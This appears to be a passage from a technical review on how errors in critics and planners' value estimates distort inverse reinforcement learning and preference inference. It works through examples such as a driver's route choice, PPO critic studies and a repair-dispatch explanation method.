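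Bellman error can be informative. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method on data from the policy itself, lower Bellman error went with lower value error. In preference inference, by contrast, the data are usually fixed and omit most alternatives. In Rawat's investment simulation, the same two types of training produced Bellman errors that differed by a factor of about 1,500, but value errors that were statistically indistinguishable.

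### Measuring critics in language models

Language models allow an unusually direct check on critics, because a researcher can return to any point in a text and sample new continuations. In the experiments below, a model attempts a math problem and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Adding a given step always produces the same longer text, so we can compare the action values of steps by comparing the values of the resulting texts. These are values under the model's own way of continuing, not the best possible one. The critic's targets contain no maximum, so maximization bias doesn't arise.

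In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) examined the critic used by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, they estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They counted an estimate as correct if it came within 0.05 of this reference. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while averaging the outcomes of just nine fresh continuations was 70–90% accurate throughout training.

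The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Close comparisons can't fully explain this. Some must have been close, since many reasoning steps barely affect the probability of success, but the averages of nine continuations still identified the best step with high accuracy. Bootstrapping didn't cause the errors, because this critic was trained on actual outcomes (λ = 1).

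The critic explained 70–90% of the variance in values, so it looked well trained by the usual measure. But a critic can score well on this measure just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the steps within a problem shift these probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is then 0.16 between problems and 0.01 within them. A critic that learns only how hard each problem is would explain 94% of the variance but couldn't rank the steps within a problem.

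Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found much the same pattern in newer models. They estimated the true value at 20 points in each of 64 solutions, using 128 to 256 continuations at all but the last point. The true value often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's estimate hardly moved. During training, the critic got better at telling successful solutions from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each solution. They call this value flattening, and it makes the estimated differences in value between actions too small.

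One cause they propose is that the critic has the same target, the final outcome R, at every token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Its average squared error over a solution therefore splits into two parts:

average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v within the solution

where v is the estimate at a token and v̄ its average over the solution. The second part penalizes any variation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimize the total error, because different continuations from the same point have different outcomes. So the penalty can explain why a critic is slow to learn differences within a solution, but it doesn't make a flat critic the right answer.

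Training the critic at only three or four well-separated points per solution reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three places along the solution. It also raised the average math score from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing the three training points at random gave no improvement over ordinary PPO, so using fewer points wasn't enough by itself.

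### Pretrained critics, no critics and better critics

Some errors come from the critic's starting point. Engineers often initialize it from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers, not to predict how unfinished ones will turn out. According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), this mismatch creates a bias that favors earlier tokens and pushes the language model toward shorter answers. The paper proposes value pretraining, in which the critic first learns to predict the actual outcomes of a fixed policy until its error is low. *VAPO* (2025) adopts this method for long chains of reasoning.

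Other researchers dropped the critic. The best-known method without one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforced MLLM* that this appeals mainly because it avoids training PPO's second network, which takes a lot of computation. The group average is a fair estimate of the value at the start of an answer, but Parthasarathi and colleagues point out that it is biased for every later token. It can be good enough for training a model, but it is useless for comparing options partway through an answer because it gives them all the same value.

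PPO's critic may not estimate values much better than the group average does. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 math problems. The group average, taken over 40 sampled answers per problem, had a mean error of 0.164. A critic trained on other problems had an error of 0.161, and one trained on the test problems themselves had an error of 0.152. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so even a perfect estimator would have shown an average error of about 0.09 where the true probability was 50%. But this noise can't hide a large advantage for the critic, since another method in the paper, which averages the outcomes of answers that have produced the same numbers so far, reached 0.136.

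That shortcut worked for arithmetic but did no better than the group average on science questions. A more general version averages the outcomes of answers with similar hidden states, which are the language model's internal representations of the text. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead trains a small estimator to predict values directly from these hidden states.

Making a conventional critic larger doesn't seem to make its value estimates more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed model, using ten random seeds for each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more with size and varied less. The researchers suggest that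 some values require more step-by-step computation than a network can do in a single pass.

They also found that GPT-5 judged values poorly when it had too little information about the model whose work it was judging. Mathematical skill isn't enough for this task, because the probability of success depends on which model will finish the solution.

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust the Critic More* that a critic can be accurate enough to replace actual outcomes if the system checks where to rely on it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. For each problem, the system compared the critic's estimates with the grades of completed proofs, and it used the critic instead of grades only if the error was low. On those problems, the model wrote up to 10,000 more tokens and the critic scored the result. This method matched GRPO's best score of 18.5% with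 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and eventually reached 20.6%.

On 256 problems that passed the check, the critic's direct estimates for partial proofs were off by 0.211 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuing each partial proof 16 times and averaging the scores reduced the error to 0.065, although some continuations finished within the limit and contributed real grades instead of critic estimates. With continuations of only 2,000 tokens, training stalled early and the model's score later fell.

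The check on each problem mattered too. When Wen and colleagues relied on the critic for every problem as soon as its average error was low, the model scored 13.1% after 40 training steps, compared with 15.3% for an otherwise similar run that kept the check. The benchmark has only 60 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The check requires returning to the same problems and completing new proofs. An IRL system would need a similar check for the options people rejected, and would have to repeat it as the proposed reward weights change, because a critic that is accurate for one set of weights may not be accurate for another.

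## How value errors change the inferred preference

If an inference system's value estimates are wrong, the preference weights that best match the recorded choices shift to compensate. For small errors, we can calculate the size and direction of this shift.

### The shift from a small error

If every option in a state has the same error in its estimated value, the error cancels out, because choices depend only on differences in value. But it can still matter at an earlier choice. If a planner underestimates the travel time of every road out of a junction by 10 minutes, it will still predict choices at the junction correctly, but it will overrate an earlier road that leads to the junction compared with one that avoids it.

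For other errors, let the value features φ(s, a) be the discounted total of each reward feature to expect after action a, such as total minutes and total harm. The true action value is w*·φ, which multiplies each feature by the person's true weight and adds up the results. The machine's estimate under weights w is w·φ + e, where e is the value error. The derivation has four steps:

1. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood picks the weights at which the model's average features equal those of the options the person chose.
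2. Changing the action values by a small amount d changes the softmax model's average features by about β × Cov(φ, d). This is the covariance across the actions available in a state, weighted by their choice probabilities and then averaged over states.
3. The machine's values differ from the true ones by d = (w − w*)·φ + e.
4. At the maximum-likelihood weights, the average features must not change, so β × [Var(φ)(w − w*) + Cov(φ, e)] = 0.

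Solving for the shift in the weights gives

w − w* = −Var(φ)⁻¹ Cov(φ, e)

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same covariance to approximate how a softmax policy responds to an error in Q, and shows that the approximation is off by at most an amount proportional to the square of that error. New weights can also change the best plan, but if the weights change only slightly, this affects the values only to second order.

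The expression Var(φ)⁻¹ Cov(φ, e) is the slope from regressing the error on the features. The part of the error that varies linearly with the features therefore shifts the inferred weights in the direction opposite to this slope. The rest of the error makes the predictions worse but, to first order, doesn't change the weights.

Suppose a driver would spend one extra minute on the road for each scenic mile. The local scenic roads also tend to be icy, and the driver would spend 1.5 extra minutes to avoid the ice on each scenic mile. The planner doesn't account for ice, so it overrates scenic roads by 1.5 minutes per mile. The inferred weight on scenery is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which wrongly implies that the driver dislikes scenery. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

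Errors matter most when the person finds the choice difficult. With two options, the formula weights each choice by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. This weight is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either option and about 0.01 when they make the same choice 99% of the time, so an error in the first case counts about 25 times as much.

The formula also shows that a small error does a lot of damage when the options hardly differ, because dividing by the variance of the features magnifies it. If two routes differ by only 0.1 units of harm, an error of half a minute in the value gap shifts the inferred weight on harm by 5. Hong and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model of behavior can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, as do Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

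### A planner that counts half the harm

In the route example, the driver takes the safe route on 73% of trips, and a planner with the correct expected harm of h = 2 infers w = 2.5. If the planner instead estimates h = 1, its value for the short route is −6 − w, and the estimated gap in favor of the safe route is w − 4. The log-odds of 73% are still about 1, so w − 4 = 1 and the planner infers w = 5, which makes the driver appear twice as cautious as they are.

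The first-order formula gives only 3.75 here because the error is too large for the approximation to be accurate. At the true weight, the planner overrates the short route by 2.5. Dividing this by the true difference in harm, 2, gives a shift of 1.25. The formula is much closer for a smaller error, such as h = 1.9, where it gives 2.625 and the exact answer is 2.632.

More data doesn't correct the estimate. The flawed system estimates w = 5 after 100 trips and after 10,000, but the standard error falls from about 0.23 to about 0.02. A Bayesian system also becomes more confident in the wrong weight unless it includes the planner's error in its uncertainty.

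If the planner misses the harm altogether, no weight can explain the driver's behavior. The short route seems 4 minutes better whatever w is, and with β = 1 the model predicts that the driver takes the safe route on only 2% of trips. If the system also infers β, the best fit is β = 0, which would mean the driver chooses at random.

The planner could arrive at h = 1 by underestimating the chance of ice. The true h is 2, a harm of 10 multiplied by a one-in-five chance, but a planner that believes the chance is one in ten gets 1. This mistake can come from a poor set of particles or from a wrong model of what the observations mean. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error that a wrong observation model causes. After one observation, the average error in the belief is at most the difference between the assumed and true observation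 probabilities, summed over observations and averaged over the current belief.

Suppose a warning sign lights up on 90% of icy days and 10% of clear ones, but the machine's estimate for clear days is 30%. If the chance of ice is 20% before any warning, the driver's belief after a warning should be 69%, while the machine's is 43%. The machine then estimates the expected harm as 4.3 instead of 6.9, and trips taken after a warning would make the driver seem 1.6 times as cautious as they are. The bound allows an average belief error of 0.32 in this case, but the actual average is 0.07, because most days have no warning and the two beliefs then nearly agree.

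A method that infers Q-values first, such as the one by Bajgar and colleagues, runs into the problem when it converts them into rewards, because that step uses the transition model. Suppose the Q-values are right, but the model gives a crash worth −100 a probability of 1% instead of 2%. With γ = 0.95, the recovered reward for using that road is too low by 0.95 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.95, as if the driver disliked the road itself. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a bound of this form, which weights the error in each transition probability by the value of the state it leads to. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines how such errors affect the values that a system computes from the recovered reward.

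### When the same planner also acts

A good objection is that the inferred weight needn't be true of the driver, because it is just a setting that makes this planner behave as the driver would. Suppose an assistant uses the same flawed planner to choose routes for the driver. Its weight is twice the true value and its estimate of the harm is half the true value, so it scores the short route at −6 − 5 × 1 = −11. The correct score is also −6 − 2.5 × 2 = −11. The two errors cancel, so the assistant makes the right choice.

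This holds as long as the situation stays the same. But as Hong and colleagues point out, the reason to infer a reward instead of copying behavior is to use the reward in environments with different dynamics or starting points. Rawat and Rust quote a description of IRL's success in guiding self-driving vehicles in "unseen driving environments", where the errors may stop canceling.

Suppose the assistant now plans a trip in another town, where the short route also takes 6 minutes and has an expected harm of 2. This time the harm comes from a dangerous crossing, and the planner estimates it correctly. The short route is worth −11 to the driver, but the inferred weight leads the assistant to rate it at −16. If the safe route takes 15 minutes, the assistant is too cautious and picks it, which leaves the driver worse off by the equivalent of 4 minutes. If the planner instead counts only a quarter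 of the harm, the same weight gives the short route a value of −8.5. The assistant is then too reckless and takes the short route even when the safe one takes only 9 minutes.

The errors may not cancel even within the original data. Suppose half of the driver's trips involve ice, where the planner counts half the harm, and half involve the crossing, where it counts the full harm. The driver takes the safe route 73% of the time in both. The best-fitting single weight is then about 3.3, which predicts that the driver takes the safe route on 33% of the icy trips and 93% of the others. This mismatch can at least alert the developers to a problem, although a wrong model of how the driver chooses could also cause it.

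The error becomes visible as soon as the assistant explains the preference it inferred. If it tells the driver "you would give up five minutes to avoid one unit of harm", that statement is wrong even if the assistant drives well. The number would also mislead any other system that used it as a fact about the driver.

Finally, developers can make the assistant worse by improving its planner. If a new planner correctly estimates h = 2 but the system keeps the old weight, the planner's value for the icy short route falls from −11 to −16. The assistant stays worse until the system infers the weights again. The same happens if a planner that uses little compute infers the weights and a better one drives.

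### Noise makes people seem erratic

Random noise in the feature estimates, unlike the systematic errors discussed so far, weakens the apparent connection between the situation a person faces and what they do. Statisticians call this attenuation.

Suppose the true value gap between two options is normally distributed across choices, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The person has β = 1, so the log-odds of choosing the first option equal the gap. The planner's estimate is the true gap plus independent, normally distributed noise, also with a variance of 1. We can then work out how the choices appear to depend on the estimate.

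Half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so the best guess of the true gap is half the estimated one. An estimated gap of 2 corresponds to a true gap of 1 on average. This alone would reduce the slope from 1 to 0.5. But the true gap still varies around that guess, with a variance of v = 0.5, and averaging the S-shaped choice curve over this variation makes it flatter. A standard approximation is

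apparent slope ≈ λ / √(1 + πv/8)

where λ is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences. With λ = 0.5 and v = 0.5, the slope is about 0.46. The system therefore infers β = 0.46 for a person whose β is 1. When it estimates a gap of 2, it expects the person to pick the better option 72% of the time, while the person would do so 88% of the time if the true gap were 2. The planner's noise has become the person's unreliability.

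The first-order formula doesn't include attenuation, because this noise is unrelated to the true features and its covariance with them averages zero. Attenuation depends on the variance of the noise, so when the noise is small, halving its standard deviation reduces attenuation by about three quarters.

A system that fixes β in advance may do worse than one that infers it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating human rationality can seriously harm reward learning. Fitting β to data from real people worked better than using a default value, even when the people had systematic biases. The study is about unreliability in people, but a noisy planner creates a similar problem. Someone with β = 1 looks less rational when judged by the planner's estimates, so setting β = 1 in effect overestimates their rationality.

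When several features matter, attenuation also distorts their inferred relative importance. Suppose a planner estimates two risks on a mountain road from 400 simulated trips per day. The risk of a traffic jam averages 30%, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The risk of an accident averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Risk | Day-to-day variation | Sampling noise | Share of variance that is real |
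|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 15 points | 2.3 points | 98% |
| Accident | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 50% |

If the risks of jams and accidents vary independently, the system will underestimate how much the driver cares about jams by about 2% and about accidents by about 50%, relative to something the planner knows exactly, such as distance. Harms further in the future have a similar problem, because more chance events come before them and the simulated outcomes vary more.

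If a planner systematically leaves out part of a rare harm, the person seems to care about that harm more than they do, whereas if its estimates are correct on average but very noisy, they seem to care less. Knowing that a planner estimates rare harms badly therefore isn't enough to tell which way to correct the inferred weight.

The cancellation objection applies here too. An assistant that acts on equally noisy estimates should give them less weight, and the attenuated weight does this automatically. But if a better planner removes the noise, the assistant will give accidents only half the weight it should. The upgrade had the opposite effect in the icy road example, where it made the assistant too cautious.

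A critic that flattens values, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, can also make people seem too reliable. If it halves every value gap without adding noise, for example, the inferred β doubles, because the person seems to respond strongly to small differences.

### The log of a simulated probability

If the system treats its value estimates as exact, the softmax formula gives choice probabilities directly. Some models have no such formula, such as one that treats the person as a planner who makes random mistakes while searching for a plan. With these models, the system can only estimate the probability of a choice by running the simulated person M times and counting how often it makes the same choice as the real person.

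This fraction is right on average, but its logarithm isn't, and inference uses the logarithm because it adds up evidence over many choices. Write p for the true probability and p̂ for the fraction. Near p, the logarithm is approximately

log p̂ ≈ log p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²)

The middle term averages zero. The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/M, so the last term creates a bias of about −(1 − p)/(2Mp). With 100 simulations and a choice probability of 5%, the bias is about −0.1. The approximation requires Mp to be well above 1. If no simulation matches, p̂ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

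*Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) tests an estimator that avoids this by adding one to both the number of matches and the number of simulations. When Mp is large, this reverses the sign of the bias and leaves its size about the same. For rare choices, the bias becomes severe. If a choice has a probability of one in a thousand, its log probability is −6.9, but with 100 simulations the estimate can't go below log(1/101), or −4.6. The system then penalizes a model too lightly for making the person's actual choice almost impossible, so it can settle on a model with too little randomness.

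No estimator that uses a fixed number of simulations can remove this bias for every p. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead let the number vary, using a method called inverse binomial sampling:

1. For each recorded choice, run the simulated person until it makes the same choice. Let K be the number of runs this takes.
2. Estimate the log probability as −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or as 0 if the first run matches.
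3. Add up the estimates for all recorded choices.

If the match comes on the fourth run, for example, the estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −1.83. The term 1/k appears only if the first k runs all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The average estimate is therefore −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, which is the Taylor series of log p, so the method is unbiased.

The method takes 1/p runs on average, so it uses most of its runs on surprising choices. Its variance per choice never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It can be noisier than fixed sampling, but over a large data set noise matters less than bias, because the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of choices, while a bias grows in proportion to that number.

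The researchers tested the method on a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their simulated player searches ahead through possible moves and scores them with a weighted sum of board features plus random noise. It ignores moves that score too far below the best one, and sometimes overlooks a feature. For each data set, they drew 100 positions from games between people, had the simulated player move in each, and tried to recover its settings from the moves.

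Fixed sampling underestimated the player's value noise even with 100 simulations per move. Inverse binomial sampling estimated it accurately with about a quarter as many. It also recovered the threshold for ignoring moves about as well as fixed sampling, with half the simulations. Neither method reliably recovered how often the player overlooked a feature, and their overall errors on that setting were similar. The researchers fixed the feature weights at their true values, so the test shows that the method can recover how someone plans but doesn't show whether it can recover what they want.

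Inverse binomial sampling can run forever if the simulated person never makes the recorded choice. Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend giving the simulated person a small chance of choosing at random, or stopping once the total likelihood falls below a threshold. Sampling can still be slow. If the simulated person has a 1% chance of moving at random and 36 squares to choose from, it takes about 3,600 runs to match a move they would make only at random. At one second of planning per run, that is an hour for one move under one set of weights.

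The method also corrects only the bias from taking the logarithm. If the simulated person's planner counts only half the harm, unbiased estimates of its choice probabilities will still lead to w = 5.

### Whether small errors accumulate

Economists disagreed about how more data affects such errors. They often estimate models of people who plan ahead, which they have to solve approximately. In *Convergence Properties of the Likelihood of Computed Dynamic Models* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2006), Fernández-Villaverde, Rubio-Ramírez and Santos argued that small errors in the solution accumulate. The upper bound they derived for the error in the likelihood grows in proportion to T × δ, where T is the number of observations and δ is the largest error in the computed policy. They concluded that a longer sample needs a more accurate solution.

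They illustrated this with 200 simulated observations from a standard model of economic growth with a known exact solution. They solved the model on grids of 2,000, 4,000 and 40,000 points and compared each version with a simple statistical model they knew was wrong.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Growth model, 2,000 points | 1,558.53 |
| Growth model, 4,000 points | 1,624.50 |
| Growth model, 40,000 points | 1,632.31 |
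| Growth model, exact solution | 1,632.34 |
| Wrong statistical model | 1,625.24 |

With the coarsest grid, the wrong model beats the right one by almost 67 points, and a difference of 5 is usually considered decisive. Yet this grid is accurate enough for most purposes, since a household following the policy computed on it would lose less than 0.05% of consumption. The estimated preferences also shifted, with the household's discount factor estimated at 0.9862 instead of 0.9896, which implies an interest rate 1.4 percentage points too high.

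Ackerberg, Geweke and Hahn (2009), in *Comments on "Convergence Properties of the Likelihood of Computed Dynamic Models"*, showed by counterexample that the bound is false and argued that even a corrected version would be irrelevant for estimating parameters. In their example, each observation is an unknown number γ plus normal noise, and the approximate model mistakenly adds a constant δ. The exact model's estimate of γ is the average of the data, and the approximate model's estimate is that average minus δ, so it is off by δ however many observations there are. But the bound on the error in the likelihood can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of observations, T, depending only on how noisy the data are.

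Under their general theorem, with unlimited data, the error in the estimated parameter is at most a constant times the approximation error, and the constant doesn't depend on the sample size. The approximation error here includes errors in the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood as well as its level. They proved the theorem for a model without dynamics and expected it to extend to dynamic ones.

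Ackerberg and colleagues are right about the main question for preference inference. The first-order formula doesn't depend on sample size either, and the driver's weight stays at 5 however many trips the system records. But a constant bias can still be large, and the constant in their theorem can be large when the options hardly differ.

The experiment by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues shows that errors in the likelihood can mislead someone comparing models, but it probably exaggerates the danger. They fitted the wrong statistical model to the data but evaluated the growth model at its true parameter values. A researcher would normally fit both, and the fitted parameters can compensate for some of the error. In the route example, the flawed planner at the true weight of 2.5 predicts the safe route on only 18% of trips, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 71 points over 100 trips.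 Refitting the weight to 5 eliminates this loss. The wrong preference then fits the data perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the value estimates are right.

More data makes the reported uncertainty more misleading, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays. Ackerberg and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals remain valid only if the approximation error shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of choices. Going from 100 choices to 10,000 therefore requires value estimates more than ten times as accurate. The bias from fixed sampling is inversely proportional to the number of simulations, so that accuracy requires more than ten times as many simulations per choice.

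Machine learning makes this condition harder to meet. Semenova (2018), in *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice*, studies a procedure that first learns how the world changes and how people act, then uses the results to compute values and infer preferences. With many variables, the learning step needs regularization, which simplifies the learned model to prevent overfitting. Regularization leaves a bias that shrinks more slowly than 1/√N for N observations, and without a correction this bias carries over into the inferred preferences.

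## Inferring a user's priorities from one disagreement, and explaining them

Sometimes an assistant has only one choice to learn from, made when a user proposes an alternative to the planner's recommendation. The inferred preference then depends entirely on one estimated value gap, and the assistant may report that preference to the user immediately. Kraske and colleagues designed a method for this situation.

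### The nearest priorities that fit

The method is meant to explain the planner's decision. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes "model reconciliation" as updating a person's understanding of the machine's model until the machine's optimal plan also looks optimal to them. To decide what to tell the user, Kraske and colleagues first estimate how the user's priorities differ from the planner's. They assume the user understands the features of the reward but weights them differently.

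Write v for the planner's reward weights, a for its recommended action and a′ for the user's alternative. The method looks for weights w that solve this problem at the current belief b:

minimize Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ|  
subject to Q(b, a′) ≥ Q(b, a) under w, and every wᵢ ≥ 0

Many sets of weights would justify the user's action, and this rule picks the set closest to the planner's own, measured by the sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance). It also tends to change few weights, which keeps the explanation short.

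The search works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidate weights from a probability distribution.
2. Use DESPOT to estimate the values of both actions under each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by its distance from v, plus a penalty if the user's action still looks worse.
4. Refit the distribution to the best-scoring candidates and repeat.

This is the cross-entropy method, which needs only scores, not gradients, so it can work with any planner. The sign of the penalty formula printed in the paper doesn't fit the text, because the formula improves a candidate's score as the two values move apart in either direction. A penalty that matches the stated problem is a constant times max(0, Q(b, a) − Q(b, a′)).

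### The repair dispatcher

Kraske and colleagues illustrate the method with a planner that sends two repairpeople to three locations over 16 time steps. The planner loses 250 points if a fault at location 1 is left for three steps, and 125 if the fault is at location 2 or 3. It also loses 5 points for sending out one repairperson and 4 for sending out the other. All five weights start at 1.

At step 5, all three locations have faults, and the planner sends both repairpeople to location 1. The user suggests sending repairperson 1 to location 2 instead. The method returns

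[0.680, 1.007, 1.000, 0.999, 1.000]

where the first three numbers are the weights on the locations' penalties and the last two are the weights on wages. The proposed message tells users that they seem "to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%" of the algorithm's level. The user can then comment or propose another action.

Even with perfect value estimates, this message would be too strong. At a weight of 0.68 the two actions are tied, and any lower weight favors the user's action over the planner's. "70% or less" would be more accurate, but only if the other weights really are the same.

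The user may also have the same priorities as the planner but different beliefs. In this problem, the sensor identifies the type of fault correctly only half the time, so people could easily disagree about what is broken. Or the user may have made a mistake, which the hard inequality doesn't allow for. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, someone with exactly the planner's weights would still pick the worse of two actions 17% of the time if their values differed by 16 points.

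The planner could be wrong. Repairperson 2 fixes any fault with a probability of 0.9. If the two attempts are independent, adding repairperson 1 raises this only to between 0.98 and 1, depending on the fault. At location 2, repairperson 1 could fix a fault with a probability of at least 0.8, provided the customer is home. Kraske and colleagues describe the planner in this simulation as suboptimal and approximate, so the user may have noticed a planning error. The method would still attribute the disagreement to a difference in priorities.

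The paper presents this single example as a proof of concept. It includes no user study and no repeated planner runs to show how much the 0.680 would vary. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be poor, especially when the user's weights are far from the planner's.

### How an error in the gap changes the message

If the follow-up plans stay fixed, each action's value is a weighted sum of features, so we can split the gap in favor of the planner's action into one contribution per weight. For example, the contributions might be 50 points from location 1, −45 from location 2 and 11 from location 3, for a gap of 16. These numbers are illustrative; Kraske and colleagues don't report theirs. Location 3 might contribute because a quick repair at location 1 frees someone to go to location 3 next.

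Lowering the weight on location 1 by 0.1 closes the gap by 5 points, while raising the weight on location 2 by 0.1 closes it by 4.5. The smallest total change is therefore to lower the weight on location 1 by 16/50 = 0.32, to 0.68. In general, the method finds the weight with the largest contribution, positive or negative, and changes it by the gap divided by the size of that contribution, as long as this doesn't make the weight negative. The 1.007 and 0.999 in the published result probably come from the random search.

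An error in the estimated gap changes the answer directly:

| Error in the gap | Estimated gap | Inferred weight on location 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.68 |
| +5 | 21 | 0.58 |
| −5 | 11 | 0.78 |
| −20 | −4 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the user's action already looks better under the planner's weights, so there is no disagreement to explain and the method leaves the weights unchanged.

Errors of 5 points can easily occur. With 500 scenarios, the gap has a standard error of 5 if the difference between the two actions' outcomes has a standard deviation of about 112, which is less than half of one penalty at location 1.

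The message can be wrong even if the estimated gap is right. Suppose the planner credits location 3 with 10 points that belong to location 1, so the contributions become 40, −45 and 21. The gap is still 16, but location 2 now has the largest contribution in magnitude. The method raises its weight by 16/45 to about 1.36, and users see a message that they place 36% more weight on location 2 than the planner does, with no mention of location 1.

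Some of the error is systematic. DESPOT searches less under actions it ranks lower, so it often underestimates the value of the user's action. The gap is then too large, and the method exaggerates how much the user's priorities differ.

### Lucky draws and shared scenarios

The search itself can introduce a bias in the other direction. Suppose each candidate gets a new planner run with new random scenarios, and the estimated gap has a standard error of 5. At a weight of 0.78 on location 1, the true gap is 50 × 0.78 − 34 = 5, so the user's action is still worse. But 16% of the time the estimate is zero or below, and the candidate avoids the penalty. If the search tries 20 candidates near 0.78, the chance that at least one avoids it is 97%. The search then prefers that candidate to 0.68, where the true gap is zero, because it is closer to the planner's weights.

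Trying more candidates makes this worse. At a weight of 0.88, each candidate has a 2.3% chance of escaping, but the chance that at least one of 100 escapes is 90%. This resembles maximization bias in critics. The cross-entropy method limits this bias by fitting its distribution to a group of good candidates and drawing new noise in each round, but each round's group is still biased toward lucky candidates.

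A well-known remedy, called common random numbers, is to evaluate every candidate on the same random scenarios. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces the technique to a 1953 paper. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, applied it to planning under partial observability. They evaluated every policy on a set of scenarios fixed in advance, so that estimated value became a deterministic function of the policy, which an ordinary optimizer could search.

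The benefit comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (2019) explains that a difficult scenario tends to hurt every option, which makes the covariance positive. If two estimates each have a standard error of 10, their difference has a standard error of 14.1 when they are independent and 4.5 when their correlation is 0.9.

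DESPOT already shares scenarios between the two actions within a run. Keeping them fixed across candidate weights as well would remove most of the advantage of lucky draws. If the scenarios overstate the gap by 5 points at the original weights, they will overstate it by a similar amount at nearby ones. The search then settles on a weight of about 0.58 every time. Kraske and colleagues don't say whether they fixed the scenarios this way.

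Making the answer repeatable does not make 0.58 any more accurate. A developer would have to repeat the search with several independent sets of scenarios to find out how far off the answer might be. Averaging the gap over ten sets would reduce its standard error from 5 to 1.6, and the standard error of the inferred weight from about 0.10 to 0.03, but it would not remove the bias against the user's action.

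Shared scenarios also need careful programming. If a simulator takes random numbers from a single list in order, an extra repair attempt at location 2 uses up the number that would have decided whether location 3 breaks down. All later events then get different random numbers under the two plans. *Luck Is Not Skill* avoids this by attaching each random draw to a particular event. Even then, sharing doesn't always reduce noise, and the paper gives a counterexample. In a simple case, a coin flip decides which of two roads is blocked, and taking the blocked road loses 10 points. If each road is simulated with its own flip, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 7.1. If they share a flip, exactly one road is always blocked, so the standard deviation is 10.

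### Explaining a choice by its expected outcomes

An assistant can also explain its choice without claiming to know the user's priorities. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) compares the feature totals expected from the planner's policy with those from a path the user draws. In the paper's example, a robot searches a grid for a missing person. Finding the person is worth 500 points, and visiting a cell of interest is worth 3.

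The robot finds the person in a far corner, and the user asks why it didn't go there by way of the cell of interest. In that run, the user's path would have earned 334 points instead of 270. But the robot didn't know where the person was. Averaged over all possible positions, the totals are:

| | Cell of interest | Missing person |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 |

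Multiplying the forecast outcomes by their rewards gives about 366 points for the planner's policy and 150 for the user's path. The user can see which outcomes account for the difference, and can object to the rewards or the forecasts separately.

These totals are discounted, so they should not be read as probabilities. The reported figures fit a 5-by-5 grid with γ = 0.95. The user's path crosses 9 of the 25 cells, so it finds the person 36% of the time, but finds on later steps add less to the total. The path reaches the cell of interest 84% of the time, but discounting lowers that total to 0.684. A plain-language explanation should use the undiscounted frequencies.

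The comparison is also a little unfair to the user because it treats the drawn path as fixed, while a real searcher would change course after detecting the person nearby. The researchers computed the policy in advance with a near-optimal solver and treated it as optimal, so the example provides little evidence about errors from an online planner. They did not test the explanations on users.

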